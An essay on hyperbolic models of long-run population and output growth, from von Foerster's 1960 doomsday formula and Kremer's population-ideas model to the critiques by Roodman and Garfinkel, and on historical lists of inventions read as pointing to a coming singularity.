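Counts of scientific papers go back only to 1675, so to study whether progress has sped up over thousands of years, researchers use estimates of world population or world output, which go back much further. Population can stand in for technology over most of history because better farming mostly meant more people. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a formula to world population, and it gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date the world would end.

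### The doomsday formula

The three were the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team argued that people may be different, because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then cope better with its surroundings and grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that this formula matched them with a typical error of about 7%:

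N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Since 0.99 is nearly 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles each time the remaining time halves. This means B is about 1 in the growth rule g = s·A^B.

The team calculated that, using only the evidence up to their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula is less accurate when run backwards. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

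The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's (2026) interview, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that he didn't really expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him. By this account, von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to predict people's future from a fixed formula, and to persuade them to limit population growth before environmental limits forced it to stop.

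### What happened after 1960

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby lists a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date. The formula then went wrong very quickly. It gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, when the real number was around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

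The population growth rate fell below the formula's prediction well before the total did. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. Population grew by about 1.8% a year in the 1980s, when the formula required 2.4%. But the total had started the period above the formula's prediction, so it didn't fall below it until the 1990s. A total can therefore keep matching a curve for twenty years after the process behind it has changed.

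Families became smaller. Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", Cohen told Gibbs. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population steady, according to *Experts* (Nater, 2026), an article for the campaign group Population Connection.

The data never fixed the date very firmly. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a date of about 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also fits reasonably well.

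### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's team said that cooperation might make growth speed up, but they had no economic model of how. The economist Michael Kremer built one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that land is limited. Output is

Y = A·p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is less than 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is Y divided by p, or A/p^(1−α).

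Next, Kremer assumes that people have more surviving children when income per person rises above a certain level, and fewer when it falls below. Income therefore returns to that level. If α is two-thirds and technology doubles, income per person doubles at first. The population then grows until p^(1/3) has also doubled, which takes eight times as many people. A 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

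Kremer then assumes that everybody has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use what anyone invents. Twice as many people will then have twice as many ideas, so technology's growth rate is c·p, where c measures how inventive each person is. Combining the steps gives the growth rate of population:

g = c·p / (1 − α)

Doubling the population doubles the growth rate, so B is 1, as von Foerster's team had found. More people produce more ideas, and those ideas raise food production, which supports more people.

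Separate evidence supports the step from technology to population. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries in the centuries before 1500. They found that countries with better land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations, but their people were not noticeably richer.

Kremer tested the whole model on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. The population grew about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people, and its size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated B from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he stopped at 1960 or 1980.

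The model also shows how growth can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose each further percentage improvement in technology becomes harder as A rises, so that technology's growth rate is c·p/A^D. The exponent for population is then

B = 1 − (1 − α)·D

If D is 1, each person contributes a constant amount of new technology rather than a constant percentage. B is still two-thirds when α is two-thirds, because a larger population supplies enough extra inventors to make up for the harder problems. If D is about 3, as research on American productivity suggests for the modern economy, B drops to 0 and the acceleration disappears. Growth can therefore keep accelerating as inventions get harder to find, but only if the difficulty doesn't rise too quickly.

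Kremer explains the recent slowdown in population growth within the same framework. Technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and richer parents have fewer children. This is a reasonable account of why the formula failed, though Kremer gave it more than twenty years after the slowdown began.

### Regions cut off by the sea

World population and technology rose together, so global totals can't show whether population growth drove technology or the reverse. For a better test, Kremer compared regions that were separated around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last Ice Age, when melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between them. They then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they all started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have ended up with more advanced technology.

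| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land. Europe, Asia and Africa came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farms and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, as did Tasmanians, who had fewer tools. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The first four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer puts the chance of a match by luck at 1 in 24.

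That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia had wheat, horses and cattle, while Australia had few wild plants or animals suitable for farming. A small region with good crops or a large one without them would be a better test, but the list includes neither. Tasmania probably had as many people per square kilometre as Australia, which Kremer attributes to the Australian desert. When he set the model to match the Old World, it predicted about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas. Many historians prefer higher estimates of the American population, which would widen that gap.

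The comparison makes it hard to argue that technology advanced at the same rate everywhere regardless of population. People also invented writing in the two largest regions but in neither of the smaller ones, so writing may have been a result of large populations rather than an independent cause of what followed.

### When combining ideas leads to a singularity

In Kremer's model, ideas come from people, but combining old ideas could also make growth speed up. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780. If inventors turned a fixed share of the possible pairs into new ideas each year, doubling the stock of ideas would roughly quadruple the number of new ideas per year. The percentage growth rate would then double whenever the stock doubled, so B would equal 1 even if the population did not grow.

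In Weitzman's model, growth eventually settles at a constant percentage rate instead of continuing to speed up. Once there are more pairs of ideas to combine than an economy can afford to develop, growth depends on how much people save and invest in new ideas.

In 2016 Ricard Solé, Daniel Amor and Sergi Valverde modelled the conditions under which combining older inventions would by itself lead to a singularity. In their models, the outcome depends on how many older inventions each new one requires and how quickly inventions age. If inventors can keep drawing on very old inventions, the total number of inventions can reach infinity at a finite date under some conditions. This can't happen if inventions drop out of use after a typical lifetime, and inventors then end up adding a roughly constant number each year.

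This suggests a role for writing and printing that Kremer's model leaves out. A written technique can still be combined with others long after the last craftsman who used it has died. Better storage of knowledge might therefore move a society from the second case towards the first, but it wouldn't remove Weitzman's limit. Because the models are theoretical, we can't use them to determine which case described medieval Europe.

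### One curve or several eras

The economist Robin Hanson thinks long-run growth came in separate eras, each with a steady exponential rate. In a 2000 paper, he fitted a series of exponentials to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the foraging era and about every 909 years in the farming era. In the industrial era, the doubling time in the model approaches 6.3 years. Output grew between 140 and 250 times as fast in each new era as in the one before. If another era brought a similar jump, output would double every two weeks or less.

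That forecast rests on two transitions. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says that later eras need not follow the same pattern, but that Hanson's projection is a reasonable guess. The growth rate the projection starts from is also faster than any the world economy has reached. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is a third as fast.

Hanson's sequence of exponential eras, like hyperbolic growth, would reach infinity at a finite date if doubling times kept shrinking in the same pattern. If each era lasts nine doublings, foraging takes about two million years, farming 8,000 years, industry 57 years and the next era four months. All the eras after that would together fit into about a day. Choosing between one curve and several eras therefore doesn't settle whether a singularity lies ahead.

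Roodman (2020) keeps the single curve but adds chance to it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay on the human trajectory. At every moment, output grows at the rate s·y^B, loses a little to decay and moves up or down with a random shock. A shock such as a plague or a lucky invention changes the level of output, and all later growth starts from the new level. Kremer's statistics didn't allow for shocks that build up in this way.

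For world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%. This feedback is weaker than Kremer found, but output in the formula still reaches infinity, with a median year of 2047. Under the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. That figure holds only if the model is right, and Roodman accepts that infinite output would break the laws of physics. He suggests that output may instead rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse by destroying something it depends on, such as natural resources.

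When Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 1 in 10 chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. With data up to 2019, its middle forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, more than double the usual rate. The model forecasts from the level of output alone, so it doesn't account for growth having stopped speeding up decades ago. An outcome with a 1 in 10 chance is not enough to reject a model. But growth was too fast for the curve around 1800 and too slow for it after 1960, as we would expect if the economy had moved from one era to another.

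### How much weight the early figures can bear

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that the data before about 1700 are too poor to support any of these curves. The sources Kremer compares put world population in the first century CE anywhere between 133 and 300 million. For 4000 BCE, one gives 7 million and another 86.5 million. If the second figure is right, population grew far more slowly in the four thousand years after 4000 BCE than in the four thousand years before.

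Estimates of world output are not an independent check on whether growth sped up. DeLong (1998), who made the first output estimates covering a million years, took the population figures from Kremer. Income per person hardly changed before modern times, so changes in estimated output for those years mostly reflect changes in population.

Garfinkel also thinks foragers, farmers and industrial workers lived in economies too different for one equation to cover. Foragers on the move can't build up much property, while farmers clear land and breed better crops. Industrial economies have coal, machines and organised research. Radiocarbon dates suggest that population growth sped up in several regions at different times, as each took up intensive farming, though archaeologists may partly be using the rise in population to decide when farming became "intensive". Some of the growth between 1500 and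 1800 came from a one-time event, the arrival of potatoes and maize in the Old World from the Americas.

Kremer's main population series gives Garfinkel some support, even if we take every figure at face value:

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 million | 0.004% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 5 million | 0.07% |
| 1–1700 | 170 million | 0.08% |
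| 1700–1900 | 610 million | 0.49% |
| 1900–1990 | 1,625 million | 1.32% |

Population rose more than a hundredfold between 5000 BCE and 1700, but its average growth rate was almost the same in the first part of that period as in the second. With B at 1, the growth rate should have risen enormously. Plagues and wars pulled down the later average, so the rate in centuries without them may well have increased. The growth rates in the table still look more like one jump with farming and another with industry than a steady climb.

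Kremer's results hide how far early growth departs from his main fit, because the fit measures errors in percentage points. It has annual growth rising by half a percentage point for each billion people, which gives 0.007% for the roughly 14 million people alive in 3000 BCE. The estimate for the next thousand years is 0.066% a year, about nine times as fast. But that gap of about 0.06 percentage points is so small compared with the 2% growth of the 1960s that it barely affects the fit.

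When Garfinkel estimated B from the population data up to 1700, the likely range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, or ordinary exponential growth. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, whereas a singularity depends on whether B is above 0. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but a range that reaches 0.5 neither rules out a fairly strong feedback nor establishes one. Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, and Garfinkel regards the two accounts as at least equally plausible. Both accept that growth is far faster now than it was ten thousand years ago.

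### Looking for writing and printing in the figures

If writing, numerals, printing and science each sped up invention, and invention fed more people, population should have grown faster after each of them. Kremer's data include Europe and China separately, so we can look:

| Change | Population | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing at Uruk, about 3350 BCE | World | 0.07% (4000–3000 BCE) | 0.07% (3000–2000 BCE) |
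| Wider printing in Song China, from 960 | China | 0.14% (800–1000) | 0.46% (1000–1100), then 0.09% (1100–1200) |
| Fibonacci's arithmetic, 1202 | Europe | 0.28% (1100–1200) | 0.31% (1200–1300) |
| Gutenberg's press, about 1450 | Europe | 0.30% (1400–1500) | 0.21% (1500–1600) |
| Scientific societies and journals, 1660s | Europe | 0.10% (1600–1650) | 0.27% (1650–1700), then 0.31% (1700–1750) |

Only Song printing and organised science came before a clear rise in growth, and both rises have other explanations. Song farmers had begun growing fast-ripening rice that gave two harvests a year. The Thirty Years' War had held back growth in early seventeenth-century Europe, so growth would have recovered with or without the Royal Society. The slowdown after Gutenberg is equally weak evidence about the effect of printing, because Europe's population was still recovering from the Black Death in the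 fifteenth century.

The figures are also too coarse to show effects of a plausible size. If printing had raised Europe's population growth by a tenth, from 0.20% to 0.22% a year, there would have been 2% more Europeans a century later, and no estimate for 1550 is accurate enough to show that difference. World totals are even less useful for detecting the effects of early writing, because the officials who used it in Mesopotamia governed a small share of the world's people.

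The usual way of drawing hyperbolic growth makes the problem harder to see. Roodman plots output against the number of years left until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales, so hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line. On his graph, the century around Gutenberg's press takes up about 3% of the width between 10,000 BCE and 2019, while the years since 1900 take up about a quarter. Even the farming and industrial revolutions look like what he calls "gentle undulations".

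Better data alone would not show why growth sped up, because different causes can produce the same curve. Imagine a population that grows by 0.1% a year at 100 million people, 0.2% at 200 million and 0.4% at 400 million. Kremer's loop would explain this with B = 1, and printing would be just one of the many inventions expected from a population of that size. But B could also be 0, with a separate cause for each rise in the growth rate, such as printing and then organised science, or equally a better plough and then a new crop. The formula includes the level of knowledge but not how people stored, copied or checked it.

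Researchers can use a more detailed model to identify a cause, but only one they have included in it. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) added institutions to the loop between people and ideas. In its simulations, the most important factor in the move to modern growth was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, for example through property rights. Jones had to infer how that share changed over thousands of years, largely from the growth he was trying to explain. A model that used cheaper books instead could probably have matched the same figures. To separate the two explanations, historians need places that had one change without the other, which studies of individual cities and regions try to find.

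## How this history came to be read as an early singularity

Writing and printing are part of accounts of the singularity because they appear in lists of great inventions and turning points, in which the gaps seem to get shorter towards the present. People have compiled such lists for more than two hundred years. The lists are a different kind of evidence from a curve of world population, which doesn't show writing or printing. The idea of a machine that designs better machines is much more recent than the lists and doesn't depend on them.

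### Condorcet's ten stages

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet wrote one of the first histories of this kind, his *Sketch*, while hiding from arrest during the Revolution. He died in prison in 1794, and the book came out the next year. The 1796 English edition, *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, divides the past into nine stages and adds a tenth for the future. The third stage ends with alphabetic writing and the seventh with printing.

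Condorcet thought the alphabet had "secured for ever the progress of the human race". Printing spread discoveries further and faster, along with the early attempts and half-formed ideas behind them, so every inventor could draw on everyone else's work. As a result, Condorcet wrote, "genius appears to have more than doubled its powers".

Besides a one-off doubling, Condorcet described a loop in which science improves teaching and better teaching speeds up science. He remarked that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematics than Newton had worked out by genius and long study. He also argued that scientists would not end up with too much to learn, because as facts pile up, people find general rules that cover many of them and simpler ways to write the rules down. Viète's use of letters for numbers is one example. Benjamin Jones's evidence on the "burden of knowledge"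 suggests that in the twentieth century this simplifying did not quite keep up with the growth of knowledge.

Some of the gains Condorcet hoped for have an obvious limit. He guessed that even in the most enlightened countries, hardly one in fifty talented people received the education they needed. Educating the rest could multiply the number of scientists by fifty, but that increase could happen only once.

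He called human progress "indefinite" and used the length of human life to explain what he meant. It might keep rising towards a limit it could never pass, or it might eventually pass any limit. He didn't know which was true of progress in general. Neither possibility requires progress to speed up, since a quantity that grows by one unit a year will also eventually pass any limit.

Condorcet's stages don't shrink steadily, either. If we date them roughly, the six from the Greek alphabet to the French Republic lasted about 450, 800, 600, 350, 190 and 155 years. He didn't use them to predict a date. He foresaw the objection that a growing population would run out of food, which Thomas Malthus made famous in 1798 in a book written partly against him. Condorcet replied that people would by then prefer to have fewer, happier children, a possibility that von Foerster's doomsday formula left out.

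### Whether the jury theorem describes an explosion

Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, claims that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The model is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each member of a group judges independently whether a statement is true, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance approaches 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 people is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

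Prasad extends this into a feedback loop. A society that makes better judgements will have better schools and medicine, so its people will be better informed and more numerous, which makes the majority's judgements better still.

Condorcet did believe in a loop of this sort, but the theorem is a poor model of an explosion because a probability can't be higher than 1. Prasad calls this ceiling "Condorcet's singularity". The group's accuracy levels off like the top of an S-curve. Going from 1 person to 101 raises it by 38 percentage points, while going from 101 to a million adds only 2.

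People can go on answering new questions even if their accuracy on each one has a ceiling. Condorcet thought so, and a defender of Prasad could make the same point in reply, but the theorem doesn't cover how many questions people answer or how fast.

It also needs independent judgements, which printing can undermine. If all 101 people take their answer from the same book, the majority is only as reliable as the book. According to Prasad, Condorcet saw a similar danger in large meetings, and wanted citizens to vote by post so that they would not form factions and stop thinking for themselves.

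Prasad's case is stronger on the wider history. He defines the hypothesis very broadly, as the possibility that accelerating knowledge and technology will radically change humanity, and the *Sketch* fits that definition even without the theorem. Condorcet also wondered whether education might improve the mental abilities that parents pass on to their children. This is fairly close to the modern idea, since smarter people could presumably find better ways to educate the next generation. But Condorcet offered it as a conjecture, and he didn't argue that each improvement would come sooner than the last.

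### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The American historian Henry Adams did give a date for the end. He finished his essay on the subject on 1 January 1909, and his brother published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), after Adams's death.

Adams took his central idea from the physical chemist Willard Gibbs, who had studied how substances change phase, as when ice turns to water. Adams treated human thought as a substance that changes in the same way. Its Religious Phase lasted from prehistory until about 1600, when a Mechanical Phase began. He named printing, the discovery of America and the telescope among the events that historians might choose as the turning point. Around 1900 the dynamo brought in an Electric Phase. After that would come an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether, the invisible substance that physicists then thought carried light.

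Adams dated the phases by what he called the law of squares, in which each phase lasts for the square root of the number of years in the one before. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase should have lasted 300², or 90,000. The Electric Phase would last √300, or about 17½ years, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last √17½, or about 4 years, and thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He added that if the Mechanical Phase ran for another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025.

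The square root of a length of time depends on the unit, so anyone can change the date by measuring in months or decades instead of years:

| Unit | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 3,600 | 60 (5 years) | 7.7 (8 months) | 1905 |
| Years | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| Decades | 30 | 5.5 (55 years) | 2.3 (23 years) | 1978 |

Adams's rule doesn't produce a singularity. Taking more square roots after 4.2 years gives phases of 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years, so later phases would level off at about a year each and could continue forever. The series stops in 1921 only because Adams had no more phases to add.

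His evidence for acceleration was more sensible than his rule, but it describes ordinary exponential growth. He wrote that, by any scientific measure, the forces at society's command were a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800 because they had doubled ten times, which is one doubling every ten years.

Adams said he was guessing for amusement, and he was unsure what would happen at the end. People might gain control of forces on a cosmic scale, or society might enter a long stationary period.

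### Von Neumann's remark and Engelbart's brick

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann, who had helped design some of the first electronic computers. They had talked about how technology kept speeding up, as if it were heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people could no longer go on living in the way they were used to.

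Ulam's remark is one sentence, written from memory about an undated conversation. It contains no list of inventions, no mechanism and no forecast. "Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers takes almost every possible value infinitely many times, whereas a function such as 1/x just keeps growing as a positive x approaches zero. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, the point was that the future would become impossible to predict, but he may just as well have meant "essential" in the everyday sense.

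Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had a plan for speeding up progress. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person and the language, tools, methods and training they use as a single system. He argued that improving those aids could let people solve harder problems without having better brains.

To show how much thinking depends on tools, Engelbart and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and copying out a passage twice exhausted the writer's arm. Engelbart asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had anything easier to write with. He expected that commerce and government would have kept records very differently, that long calculations and arguments would have been too much trouble for most people, and that many would have given up trying to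 add to knowledge.

He wanted the researchers who built the new tools to be their first users, so that each improvement would help them make the next. He later called this "bootstrapping". In 1968 his team demonstrated a computer mouse, linked documents and a shared screen on which two people in different cities could work together.

Of the writers here, Engelbart had the most practical version of self-reinforcing progress, because he asked what a particular group of people should build next. His example of a pencil attached to a brick shows only what people lose when a tool gets worse. Replacing a good pencil with a perfect one may help a writer very little, because the writer still has to think of what to write. Engelbart did not predict runaway progress.

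### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, did predict that. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
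2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

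The third step needs an extra assumption about how large the improvements are. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink too quickly, and each round must not take too long. Both conditions depend on how hard it is to make better machines, which Good's definition does not specify.

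Good's argument also does not depend on the history of writing and printing. That history matters only to someone who thinks earlier inventions were a slower case of the same process and therefore indicate how large the gains are likely to be.

### Vinge and the three schools

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did most to make "the Singularity" a familiar term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he quoted both Ulam and Good. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered intelligence greater than ours essential. Without it, he thought, people would merely get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

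Vinge compared the singularity to the origin of the human mind. Animals can adapt to a problem, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such trials much faster than we do would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. By this comparison, everything from clay tablets to the computer belongs to a single era, in which human minds determined the pace of invention.

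One passage in Vinge fits writing and printing better. He argued that superhuman intelligence might come from people working closely with computers, and added that any improvement in finding information and passing it on is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, which would include a printed table of logarithms. Vinge applied the idea to workstations and the Internet and did not list earlier inventions.

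By 2007 people were using "singularity" for so many things that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, to separate them:

| School | Main claim | Bolder claim | What writing and printing could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict when new technologies will arrive | That earlier inventions did speed up later ones |
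| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will produce minds smarter than ours | We can't predict what happens after that | Very little, since they didn't produce new kinds of mind |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence | How strong feedback was when human minds stayed the same |

The last column is not Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that the three main claims are compatible but the bolder ones contradict each other. For example, if nobody can predict what happens after smarter minds arrive, nobody can use a curve to predict the technology of the following decades.

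Yudkowsky's division explains much of the confusion about early singularities. A person can accept either Good's argument or the claim that printing sped up science without accepting the other. Only the first school relies on long lists of inventions.

### Three lists that end in the 2040s and 2050s

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins published one such list in *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983). A "mindstep" is an irreversible change in how people understand their place in the universe. Hawkins linked the mindsteps to new technologies, including pictures, writing, mathematics, printing, the telescope, the rocket and the computer. He noticed that the gaps between mindsteps were getting shorter, and fitted an equation to them. The equation gave further mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with the series ending in 2053.

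The gaps between those dates are 24 and 6 years, so each is a quarter of the one before. The next would be a year and a half, and all the remaining gaps add up to 2 years, which is why the series stops in 2053. Running the same ratio backwards puts the earlier steps in 1925 and 1541, close to the first liquid-fuelled rocket (1926) and Copernicus's book on the Sun and planets (1543). But the two steps before them fall in about 5 CE and 6100 BCE, each thousands of years from the first writing. The series is also hard to refute because its author hasn't said what the next event will be, so someone determined to find a mindstep for 2021 could choose ChatGPT, which came out late in 2022.

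The best-known version of this reading is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he set out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a 2001 essay and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In his view, evolution and technology both use the results of one stage to produce the next, so each stage comes sooner. His chart runs from the first living cells through writing, the printing press and the experimental method to the personal computer. When one technology reaches its limits, he argues, people switch to another, as engineers went from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to chips. A series of S-curves can thus add up to one long exponential curve.

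Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. If the pace doubles every decade, so that the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 times the old rate, they add up to 20,460 years of progress. This would transform the world, but it is exponential growth, with B at 0. Kurzweil also thinks the exponential rate itself is rising exponentially, which would be faster still but would not reach infinity at any date. He chose 2045 for the singularity because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His date is therefore a forecast about computers and does not depend on the history of the printing press.

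The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has the neatest list. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), started with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, the theory and first working machines followed after another century, and the World Wide Web arrived half a century after that. He then found that the main chapters of human history also fitted a series of halving intervals. The unit is a long human lifetime of 80 years, and the series ends in about 2040:

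| Years before 2040 | Date | Some of what Schmidhuber puts there |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 8200 BCE | Farming and permanent settlements |
| 5,120 | 3080 BCE | The first high civilisations, and writing |
| 2,560 | 520 BCE | Greek science, philosophy and democracy |
| 1,280 | 760 CE | Printing in China, and the spread of Islamic science |
| 640 | 1400 | Printing in Europe, guns, voyages of exploration and the start of the Scientific Revolution |
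| 320 | 1720 | The Enlightenment and steam engines |
| 160 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines and modern chemistry |
| 80 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
| 40 | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |

Two earlier rows go back to about 39,000 BCE. In a second essay that year, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, he forecast the next two steps. Around 2020 many computers would have more raw computing power than a human brain, and around 2030 self-improving programs might begin a runaway evolution of "superminds". He placed these forecasts where the pattern had left a gap, so they are not evidence for it.

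Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10%, but this margin makes it easy to find matches by chance. If important dates were scattered at random on a logarithmic scale like his, each would have a 29% chance of falling within 10% of one of his points. With five candidate dates for each point, the chance that at least one fits is 82%. Even so, some of his own entries fall outside the margin. The Web, for example, appeared in 1990, 50 years before 2040, but the pattern calls for 40.

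### Why almost any list seems to speed up

We remember recent events in much more detail than distant ones. Someone listing the milestones of the past century might include radio, penicillin, the transistor and the Web, but give a whole millennium of the Bronze Age only one entry. The gaps between entries will then shrink towards the present even if nothing has sped up.

Schmidhuber raises this objection himself. He suggests that people may remember, and history books may record, about the same amount from each of a series of periods, where each period is twice as long as the next. Suppose a society makes exactly one important invention every year for 5,120 years, and a historian has room for one invention from the first 2,560 years, one from the next 1,280, one from the next 640, and so on. The gaps between the inventions in the historian's book will roughly halve each time, even though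 the pace of invention never changed.

Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525, who might have noted that Europeans began printing in about 1444, reached America 48 years later and began the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the next would be 12, 6 and 3 years, and history would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber adds that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the end of the series, which gives him a reason to notice patterns that fit and overlook those that don't.

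If memory explains the pattern, each author should place the end fairly near their own time, as all four did. Adams put it 12 years ahead, Schmidhuber 34, Kurzweil 40 and Hawkins 70. Real acceleration could also explain why the later writers put the end within a lifetime, since they were closer to it. It is harder for acceleration to explain why Adams, looking at much of the same history, chose a date more than a century earlier than theirs.

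Kurzweil's chart makes the problem worse. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. If an event happened 1,000 years ago and the next one is already on the list, the gap between them can't be more than 1,000 years. For an event 10 years ago, the gap can't be more than 10, so the recent gaps have to be short. Kevin Kelly, who writes The Technium, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the singularity will appear close to the present on a chart like this whenever someone draws it.

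Invention may still have sped up. Incomes, populations and the number of scientific papers have all grown much faster in recent centuries than in ancient times, and those figures don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. But because of the bias, a list of milestones can't show how much of the apparent acceleration is real.

A longer list and a fixed counting rule should do better. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner tried this with more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number in each period by the world's population and found that the rate had peaked in 1873. Because this rate is per person, the total could still rise as the population grew. The result also depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the history, but it shows how much the answer can change with the method.

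### Modis's milestones and Kurzweil's reply

To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists compiled by others, from sources that included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists disagree about many events and dates, but all of them show the gaps between events shrinking at a similar rate. Kurzweil argued that the trend would not appear in lists from such different authors if it came from one person's prejudices.

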